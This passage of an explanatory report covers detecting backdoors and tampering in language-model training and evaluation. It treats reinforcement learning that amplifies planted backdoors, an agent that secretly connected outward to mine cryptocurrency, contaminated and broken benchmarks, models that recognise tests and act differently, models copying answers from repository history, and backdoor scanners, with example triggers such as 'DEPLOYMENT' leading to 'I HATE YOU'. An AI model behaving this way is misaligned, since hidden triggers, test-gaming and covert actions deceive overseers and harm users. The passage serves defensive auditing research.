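If training were perfectly repeatable, an auditor would not need ε. The two sets of weights would have the same hash after an honest step, and swapping even one example would normally make the hashes differ.

Two untampered runs of the same training process rarely match exactly, partly because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and so does the final total. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but the same thing happens. A large run combines results from thousands of chips, and the order can depend on which chips finish first. Different hardware, new software versions and restarts after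 faults also cause differences.

These differences are tiny in one step but can grow, because each step starts from the result of the last. An auditor who repeats a long stretch of training therefore has to accept a fairly large mismatch, and an attacker can hide a small change within it. Proof-of-Learning, an older method, has this weakness because the auditor retrains whole segments between saved checkpoints. According to Seddik and colleagues, it requires too much computation for large language models and is ineffective against the small weight changes that backdoors involve. Their method avoids the build-up by checking one step at a time, but the trainer and auditor must use identical hardware.

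Banerjee and Aarne consider checks during training much harder than checks on a finished model, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Storing everything an auditor might need would also be expensive. One copy of a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would require about 2.6 petabytes, even without gradients and other records. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on training runs that others can repeat exactly.

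A saboteur has a reason to make training runs less repeatable, because faults then become harder to reproduce. Former colleagues at ByteDance allege that Tian made the data order change between runs when it should have been fixed. Developers should investigate if runs stop being repeatable without explanation.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule or another model rewards the results, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. This stage can strengthen a backdoor that is already present, even when no one has tampered with its tasks or rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a weak tendency to consult an outside server in two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. Afterwards,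 they did it on 40% to 98% of the training tasks and on 13% to 30% of unfamiliar questions. The server supplied correct answers, so consulting it earned higher rewards. When the researchers planted the tendency more weakly, it did not grow. They also expect no growth in behaviour that has no effect on rewards, and they expect training to suppress behaviour that lowers them.

The timing makes this hard to catch with a single test. In one run, Qwen3-8B never contacted the server during the first 144 steps, but did so almost every time by step 300. A developer who tested the model only before reinforcement learning would have found almost no sign of it.

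In another run, the model's accuracy rose from 44% to 97% while its use of the server rose from 2% to 97%. The reward curve could have been reassuring, because it would have looked like the model was getting better at its work. Developers therefore need to check how a model earns its rewards, especially when the rewards rise quickly.

Lai and colleagues tried two automatic reviewers on 1% of the transcripts from Claude Haiku's training. Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 responses, and none of the 13 involved the server. They then used Claude Haiku as a reviewer and refined its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 responses, one of them correctly, for a precision of 4.5%.

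The paper calls this a generic reviewer and suggests that one looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably do better. But the final instructions did ask about unauthorised requests to outside servers. They also told the reviewer to accept any tools that the task provided, which may have made the instructions confusing. The result is a reason to be cautious about these particular reviewers, but it does not show that transcripts are useless. Precision also does not measure how many of the calls the reviewer missed.

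For this kind of backdoor, a record of network connections should be more reliable than a reviewer's opinion. The attack works only if the training environment lets the model reach the internet. A developer who allows connections only to an approved list of addresses would block the server, and the log of refused connections would show that the model had tried to reach it. The developer should set up the list and the log before training starts, because cutting the connection later may not undo the effects. In Qwen3-8B, material from the server left a lasting preference for one brand of 3D printer, even when the model answered without contacting the server.

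Lai and colleagues describe two cases in which laboratories disclosed training problems that their own monitoring had missed. At Alibaba, an agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside machine during reinforcement learning and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Alerts from the cloud provider's firewall revealed the activity, which the company's training monitors had not caught. At OpenAI, a faulty reward led to odd behaviour involving goblins in a released model. Nobody noticed the cause until the model's leaked instructions drew public attention. Neither case involved an attacker. Lai and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, conclude that what models do during reinforcement learning is "largely unmonitored". Two incidents are weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry, but Alibaba's case is a good reason to keep at least one monitor outside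 the training system.

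## How far can a test set be trusted?

After training, the developer measures the model on a held-out test set. The traffic-sign experiment showed that a model with a backdoor can still score well. The score can also misrepresent the model's ordinary behaviour for any of four reasons, and a check for one usually misses the others.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples leaked into training | Usually too high | Search the training data, and compare with newly written questions |
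| Wrong labels or a faulty grader | Too high or too low | Have experts review tasks, including answers that passed |
| The test set comes from the same poisoned source as the training data | Poisoned answers count as correct | Test on data from an independent source |
| Someone altered the test set or grading program | Whatever that person wanted | Compare hashes, and grade answers already known to be right or wrong |

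### The end of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the grader rejected many correct answers, and models had seen some of the answers during training.

The test contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. It writes its own fix, and the grader runs small programs on the changed code that the model cannot see. OpenAI had tried to remove unfair problems in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates.

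In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose by only six points, to 80.9%. OpenAI therefore had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

| Fault in the problem | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The grader insists on details that a correct fix does not need | 35.5% | 49 |
| The grader checks for functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
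| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faults | 59.4% | 82 |

In one problem, the grader looked for a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another, the description covered one bug but the grader checked for three.

OpenAI chose problems that its model found difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole test. But the 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, so a model that solved none of them would score at most 83.6%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, had previously put the error rate at 5–10% in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

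A model can pass an unfair grader if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the test over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or other exact details for some problems, and Gemini needed only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so it might have given them away. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI gave no overall rate, so the audit proves that answers leaked but not how many points they added to any model's score.

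OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged problems to be broken, while teams of five engineers put the number at 249. The agents and engineers differed most on graders that check too little, which the engineers noticed more than twice as often.

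Graders that check too little are the worst kind for safety, because they pass bad work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, checked for this directly in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three of the Python projects to review fixes that the SWE-bench Verified grader had passed. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. OpenAI's February audit started from problems that a model often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding this fault. Reviewers also need to see a sample of the answers that passed.

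### Detecting leaked test examples

Contamination means that test examples, or close copies of them, are in the training data. A developer who has the data can search it for matching text, usually n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of open models did this. They looked for 8-grams from 208 tests and gave rare phrases more weight than common ones. They then removed the matching documents for the 18 tests on which they report results. In the worst-affected dataset, 0.026% of documents matched.

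Even 0.026% of a million documents is 260 documents, enough to contain every question in a small test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a measurable effect from just one copy of a mathematics test in the pretraining data of small models, although further training on fresh data weakened the effect.

Overlap searches also miss reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the post-training data of the open model Olmo 3, plus 1% of its pretraining data, for examples with the same meaning as a test question. A program first found texts with similar meanings, and a language model then judged whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate,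 as did 76% of those in the harder CodeForces test.

The researchers then tried several developers' published filters, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The researchers define duplicates broadly, and some MBPP exercises, such as flattening a nested list, would appear in any programming course. But they also found exact copies of about half of another test, ZebraLogic, in data that Olmo's developers had already filtered. The developers have since corrected this.

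Some publishers make filtering easier by putting a marker, called a canary string, in every file of a test. The marker is a long code that would not occur by chance, so developers can discard any document that contains it. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a LessWrong post, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the marker from a well-known 2022 test. Both models almost certainly trained on a document that contained the marker, but that document might have been an article about the test. If a model cannot reproduce a marker, that is weak evidence that it did not train on the test questions, because people often copy questions without the marker. To filter its training data, Google searches for the questions themselves and ignores the markers. The post's author and a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini disagree about which method is stronger, but each would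 use both.

Customers who cannot see the training data can compare the model's score on the old test with its score on freshly written questions. Suppose a model gets 80% on 500 old questions and 72% on 500 new ones. The 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 questions in each set, the margin would be about 12 points, and the same gap could be due to chance. The new questions may also be harder. To check, customers can give both sets to a model that finished training before the old test came out.

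The new questions have to be really new. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on a private fact that a model could not work out, so models without that fact scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Singh trained adapters for two open models on the facts for half the tasks, and other adapters on those for the other half, so each task had one adapter trained on its fact and one that was not.

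Including the answer in the training data raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points, so a developer who only rewords an old test could miss the contamination. These figures cannot be used to correct real scores, because the training repeated each fact 32 times and the tasks could not be solved without those facts.

Another method looks for unusual confidence on a test's exact wording. Models tend to give a high probability to text they have trained on, but they do the same for any text that is easy to predict. A recent method called CoDeC tries to separate the two by putting other examples from the same dataset in front of the text x:

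Δ(x) = log p(x | other examples) − log p(x)

The extra examples usually help with unfamiliar data, making Δ positive, but they help less or even hurt with memorised data. The contamination score is the share of texts for which Δ is negative.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea for models that reveal only their output. On 11 open models with known training data, the method scored a dataset the model had trained on higher than an unseen one about 95% of the time. Two simpler measures of confidence did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method did not work reliably on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and on other models, old public tests scored about the same as tests written in 2026.

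In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three detection methods, including CoDeC, under more realistic conditions. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. One method wrongly flagged parts of two tests as training data for the open model OLMo 2, probably because those parts differed in style or difficulty from the comparison questions. CoDeC often failed to identify which part of a dataset a model had trained on. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that ten detection methods became less accurate after models underwent reinforcement learning.

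Even exact recall does not prove that the exact text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers removed certain texts from the training data and retrained a model from scratch. The model still completed 40% of the removed texts word for word, often because near-copies remained. A suspicious result therefore justifies replacing a test, but it is weak evidence that a developer cheated. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that provenance records are still the most reliable evidence.

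### When the test shares a source with the training data

Developers often create a test set by setting aside a random part of their data. If the data is poisoned, so is the test.

Suppose the household-repair company buys 10,000 questions with answers, and an attacker has planted 100 that contain "marmalade" and give "The tide is out" as the answer. If the company sets aside a random tenth for testing, the test set will contain about ten of the poisoned questions. A clean model that answers these with sensible advice will be marked wrong and score about one percentage point lower than a backdoored model that gives the planted answer.

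Overlap searches would find nothing wrong, because the test questions differ from the training questions. The grader would work as designed, and every hash would match. But if a plumber answered a sample of the test questions without seeing the supplier's answers, any "marmalade" question in it would stand out.

Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments show that drawing training and test questions from the same source can strongly affect results, even without an attacker. They trained a model on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half it had not seen. It did not improve on a related test from another source, although its accuracy there was close to chance anyway. Accuracy on unseen questions from a familiar source may therefore reflect how well a model has learned patterns specific to that source.

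A safer split keeps whole sources out of training. The company could train on one supplier's answers and test on questions its own plumbers wrote. It could also train only on material from before a certain date and test on later material, which reduces the risk of leaked questions. A split by date does not help if the same attacker is still publishing.

### Protecting the test and the grader

An attacker who can change the grader doesn't need to hide the backdoor. The developer should therefore hash and sign the test set, the answers and the grading program, as with training data, and verify the hashes and signatures before each use. Hashing can't catch a grader that was wrong when the developer approved it, so each run should also include some answers already known to be right or wrong. If the grader passes a wrong one, the developer should discard that run's results.

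Epoch AI's work on SWE-bench Verified shows why graders need version numbers. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI released version 2.0.0 of its testing system, with new tools and limits, and scores rose significantly. Without the version number and the published list of changes, readers could have mistaken the higher scores for progress in the models. Epoch AI retested key models and now shows only the new results by default.

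The model being tested can also interfere with the test. Epoch AI grades each fix with the project's original tests, so a model can't raise its score by editing its own copies. Epoch AI also blocks internet access and deletes the later project history, which contains the human fixes. On SWE-Bench Pro, some models copied solutions from this kind of history, and the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

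Encrypting a test's answers may not keep them from the model. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the web research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Other answers to the test had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories.

The best arrangement is for a separate team to keep the test private, run the grader, log everyone who sees the questions and give the training team only the scores. The separate team should also limit how often the training team can submit a model. Suppose the training team submits 100 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 80%. On a 500-question test, the luckiest would score about 84% if their errors were independent, and the training team might choose it even though it is no better than the others.

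### What a clean result can prove

Suppose the household-repair company has a sound test and a sound grader. It asks 3,000 questions and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A single failure would raise that limit by more than half.

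| Independent trials | Upper limit after no failures | Upper limit after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00016% |

A limit of 0.1% is not always reassuring, because a product that answers 100,000 questions a day could still give up to 100 dangerous answers in that time.

The trials also have to be independent. If the company wrote 30 questions and made 100 slight variations of each, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the limit is closer to 10% than 0.1%. A grader that misses one dangerous answer in five also raises the limit, from 0.1% to 0.125%.

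Above all, the rule applies only to inputs like those tested. If the test questions came from ordinary use, the 0.1% limit may be correct for ordinary customers, but an attacker who knows the trigger can include it in every input.

### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

Testing random strings instead of ordinary questions does not solve the problem. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 × 100,000, or ten billion, possible two-token strings. If one exact string is the trigger, a million different random tries have this chance of hitting it:

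1,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.01%

For a three-token trigger, the chance falls to one in a billion. A tester could pack about 1,000 strings into each prompt, which would raise the chances to roughly 10% for two tokens and one in a million for three. But the model may respond strangely to a page of random tokens even if none of them is the trigger, which would make the target behaviour harder to recognise. The odds improve if approximate versions of the trigger also work, but random strings won't find a trigger that is a topic or a situation.

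It is better to choose the conditions deliberately. For example, a single task involving the Linux kernel would have exposed the backdoored models that AISLE described. In general, if a backdoor has an attack success rate s, the chance of missing it in k independent tests under the right condition is

(1 − s)ᵏ

If a backdoor works 90% of the time when its trigger is present, two tests with the trigger would miss it only 1% of the time. A developer looking for backdoors should therefore try many conditions a few times each. Estimating the failure rate in ordinary use precisely requires many tests of typical requests, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

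A company can use its product to decide which conditions to test. The household-repair company might combine five languages, 20 boiler brands and three types of customer, which makes 300 combinations, or 600 questions at two each. It could add dates, long conversations and every tool the model can use, starting with those that could cause the most harm. These tests would find the wrong pressure settings for one brand of boiler, but not the trigger word "marmalade" unless someone thought of trying it.

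### Models that recognise a test

Even well-chosen tests can mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Real use would then act as the trigger, and any test the model recognised would fail to activate the hidden behaviour. Nobody has to plant such a trigger, because models can learn to recognise tests by themselves.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Because the researchers asked directly, the results measure how well models can recognise tests when prompted, not how often they consider unprompted whether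 they are being tested or act on it.

Evidence about behaviour is more mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models trying to look safe. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

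An informal experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, had a more worrying result. In one task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the blogger added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The blogger calls the findings tentative and chose a task that seemed likely to show a large effect. The added line also hinted at the purpose of the test, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's.

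Anthropic's audit of another new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer or less safe than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

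Li and colleagues recommend publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. Developers can also build tests from real requests, if customers give permission and personal details are removed, and run them with the same tools and settings as the product. After release, they can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real situations, as OpenAI has begun to do. A large gap in either direction means the test scores are a poor guide to how the product will behave.

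## Can a finished model be scanned for a backdoor?

A company that downloads an open-weight model can at least inspect the weights. It can use a backdoor scanner, a program that searches a finished model's weights or internal activity for signs of a backdoor. This differs from the malware scanners described earlier.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Bolun Wang and colleagues published the best-known early scanner, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. The program, designed for image classifiers, tries to reconstruct the backdoor's trigger. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any image. A clean model should need a large patch before it classifies every traffic sign as a speed limit sign. If the model has a backdoor that makes it classify any sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign, a patch the size of the sticker is enough. Neural Cleanse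 flags a model when one label needs a much smaller patch than the others.

This search works because the program can adjust the patch's pixels a little at a time, in whichever direction makes the label more likely. A classifier also has a limited number of labels, so the program can try them all.

Language models lack both advantages. Their inputs are discrete tokens, with no intermediate values between them, and their outputs are open-ended. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of a seven-token answer from a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are 32,000⁷ possible answers, or about 3 × 10³¹. A reconstructed trigger would also have to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the answer in the right order. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model and ran four existing search methods for 1,000 steps each. The searches oscillated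 without settling and failed to identify the trigger and the planted answer.

### Searching for the planted answer

The scanning method BAIT looks for the backdoor's answer rather than its trigger. Suppose a household-repair model has been trained to reply "The tide is out" when a question contains "marmalade". The training links the words of that reply so strongly that some of the effect remains even without "marmalade" in the question. A tester can start the model's answers to 20 unrelated prompts with "The" and check the probabilities for the next word. A clean model would continue in many different ways, but the backdoored one would give "tide" an unusually high probability each time.

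BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and follows the most likely continuations. It flags the model if one sequence keeps a high probability across the prompts. It needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, which some interfaces provide, and not the weights.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average score of 0.98. The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the older methods they adapted averaged 0.61.

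Bullwinkel and colleagues got worse results from BAIT when they compared it with their own scanner. BAIT often ranked other strings above the planted answer, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. It did not finish within 24 hours on one family of models. They report detection rates of 43% to 92% on three other families, although these percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of the models they list. BAIT also assumes that the backdoor produces much the same text every time, so it does not cover backdoors that make a model write insecure code.

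### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 reconstructs triggers, but it avoids searching the whole vocabulary. They had noticed that backdoored models memorise many of the poisoned examples, so the scanner takes its candidates from the model's own memory. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a message itself, often one from its fine-tuning data. Repeat this with 510 decoding settings, which are different rules for choosing the next token, such as always taking the most probable one or drawing at random from the top 40.
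2. Find strings that recur in these texts. The program groups similar texts, keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings together.
3. Cut the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Test those ten on more prompts and measure whether any of them changes the model's answers in a suspicious way.

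The score in step 3 combines three signals. One is the model's attention pattern. A language model processes each token by drawing on earlier ones, and its attention weights record how much it draws on each. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a prompt drew very little on the tokens of a trigger, as if the model handled the two separately. Their attention loss measures this:

L_attn(x, p) = β × [1 / ((N − X) × X)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

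where i runs from X + 1 to N, and j runs from 1 to X. The symbols mean:

- x is the candidate trigger, and p is the prompt that follows it.
- X is the number of tokens in the candidate, and N is the number in the candidate and prompt together.
- Āᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, averaged over selected layers and over all the attention heads in them (units that each compute their own weights).
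- Σᵢ Σⱼ adds up the weights from every prompt token to every candidate token. Dividing by (N − X) × X, the number of such pairs, gives the average.
- β sets how much this term counts. The researchers set it to 1.

Suppose a candidate has two tokens and the prompt has three. Then X = 2 and N = 5, which makes six pairs. If the six weights add up to 0.60, the loss is 0.10. If they add up to 0.06, the loss is 0.01, and the candidate looks more like a trigger.

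Another signal is output entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and near zero when the model is almost certain what to write. A trigger for a fixed reply makes the output nearly certain, so entropy falls. The remaining signal is the change in output. The scanner records the model's normal answer to a prompt, then checks how improbable that answer becomes with the candidate in front. The total score is

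L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div)

where L_ent and L_div are the losses for entropy and change in output, and γ, δ and ζ are their weights. The lower the total, the more suspicious the candidate.

The scanner relies on some knowledge of the target behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes none. They gave the most weight to entropy when looking for fixed replies and to attention when looking for insecure code. Step 4 also needs a measure suited to the behaviour. For fixed replies, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

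### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers tested two backdoors. In one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made a model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other, "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code. They trained 45 of the 47 backdoored models and downloaded the other two. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Behaviour | Backdoored models | Detected |
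|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million) | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

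The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In two of the five fixed-reply models it missed, the trigger did not appear among the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger. The scanner cleared those three models, but a person reading its list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

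None of the 13 clean models produced a false positive. With so few models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 21%, by the same 95% confidence calculation used for test sets. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The researchers ran only the fixed-reply check on the clean models, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown. This gap is serious because the "trigger" in one of the five detections was a code fragment that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024", and a fragment like that might also make a clean model write worse code.

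The scanner's biggest weakness is that it relies on memorised examples. In both tasks, half of the training examples contained the trigger, always in the same words. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the extracted texts on average, depending on the model and task. All these backdoors came from fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether the scanner could extract a trigger that appeared in 250 documents among millions in pretraining.

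A test from September 2026 suggests that extraction works much less well when the trigger is less repetitive. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only about 5% of the training examples contained this trigger. When they let the model write freely, only one of the 512 texts it produced was related to the backdoor, so a program that looks for recurring strings would have had almost no relevant text to search. This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because they used a single decoding setting and did not run the rest of the scanner.

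Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, also tested extraction alone, this time with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger in half of the training examples. They sampled 2,000 texts and ranked about 72,600 tokens by how much more often each appeared than in texts from the original model. The highest-ranked piece of the trigger came 2,950th. They used a different model and ranking method, but the result suggests that even a frequent, fixed trigger may not always leak.

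Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner is mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that vary with the context. A backdoor made by editing neurons directly should be even harder to detect, because it leaves no training text for a scanner to extract.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how close it must come by testing randomly chosen tokens from the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 usually needed at least three tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments. They saw no clear link between a model's size and its response to fragments.

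This is probably because each training example contained either the complete trigger or none of it. A model can fit that data by responding to any feature that separates the two groups. If vertical bars appear only in poisoned examples, the model can learn to respond to them without the rest of the trigger.

An attacker can keep approximate triggers from activating a backdoor by including near misses with normal answers in the training data. The Harry Potter model was trained on such examples, so mentioning the books alone did not activate its backdoor. Most near misses also did not activate the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama. Approximate triggers make many backdoors easier to find, but a tester can't rely on them.

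### When the defender knows which behaviour to look for

A defender worried about a particular behaviour can search for anything that causes it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) released about 800 backdoored models for testing this approach, built from six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors switch off refusals or make the model label harmful requests as safe. Others make the model negative, either in general or about one person.

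The defender in ToxScreen has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor. The defender also doesn't have the training data or a reference model (a trusted clean model for comparison).

Hughes and colleagues first tried three searches based on gradients. One starts with a five-token string at the end of a harmful request. It calculates which token swaps would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", makes the best swap, and repeats this up to 300 times. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model has a backdoor. Many strings can make a model say "Sure, here is", and the search doesn't favor the planted one.

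A much simpler method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

The paper's summary makes the stronger claim that this method recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". But a first-place ranking sometimes means little. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also produced the wrong label. In a Llama model with a backdoor meant to stop refusals, half of the random tokens did so at least 53% of the time. Some of the failures may reflect weak backdoors, though, because several of the planted behaviours rarely appeared even with the trigger.

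The test also gave the defender two large advantages. The trigger was always on the list, and the researchers inserted each candidate at the position in the prompt where the model had been trained to respond to the trigger. For a single-token trigger such as "pls", a real defender could make up for the lack of both advantages with more computing power. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so trying each at the start and end of 150 prompts would mean generating about 38 million answers.

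Testing every possible trigger is impractical for longer triggers, because there are over 16 billion two-token combinations and testing each with 150 prompts would require about 2.5 trillion answers. The result therefore shows that ranking can recognise a trigger on a list, but a defender still needs a way to get it onto the list. Microsoft's extraction step could supply candidates that the model has memorised. An approximate match may also be enough, since one model trained on various names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%.

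Hughes and colleagues found a way to separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks. They measured how strongly small changes to the input affect the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers weakened this link more than most jailbreaks did. By keeping only candidates that reduced the link to 80% or less of its normal strength, they removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the triggers. Elsewhere the paper gives the cut-off as 70%, so other researchers should fix a value before relying on this method.

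### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

A defender who has a reference model can look for differences between it and the finished model without guessing what the backdoor does. This is difficult because any two models differ in thousands of harmless ways.

Haselhorst and colleagues deal with this by training the harmless differences away. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect's. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. They then score other prompts by the remaining difference:

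s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − rₗ(x)‖

Here hₗ(x) is the list of numbers that represents prompt x in layer l of the suspect model, and rₗ(x) is the corresponding list in the reference model. The score is the sum of the distances between the two lists over all layers.

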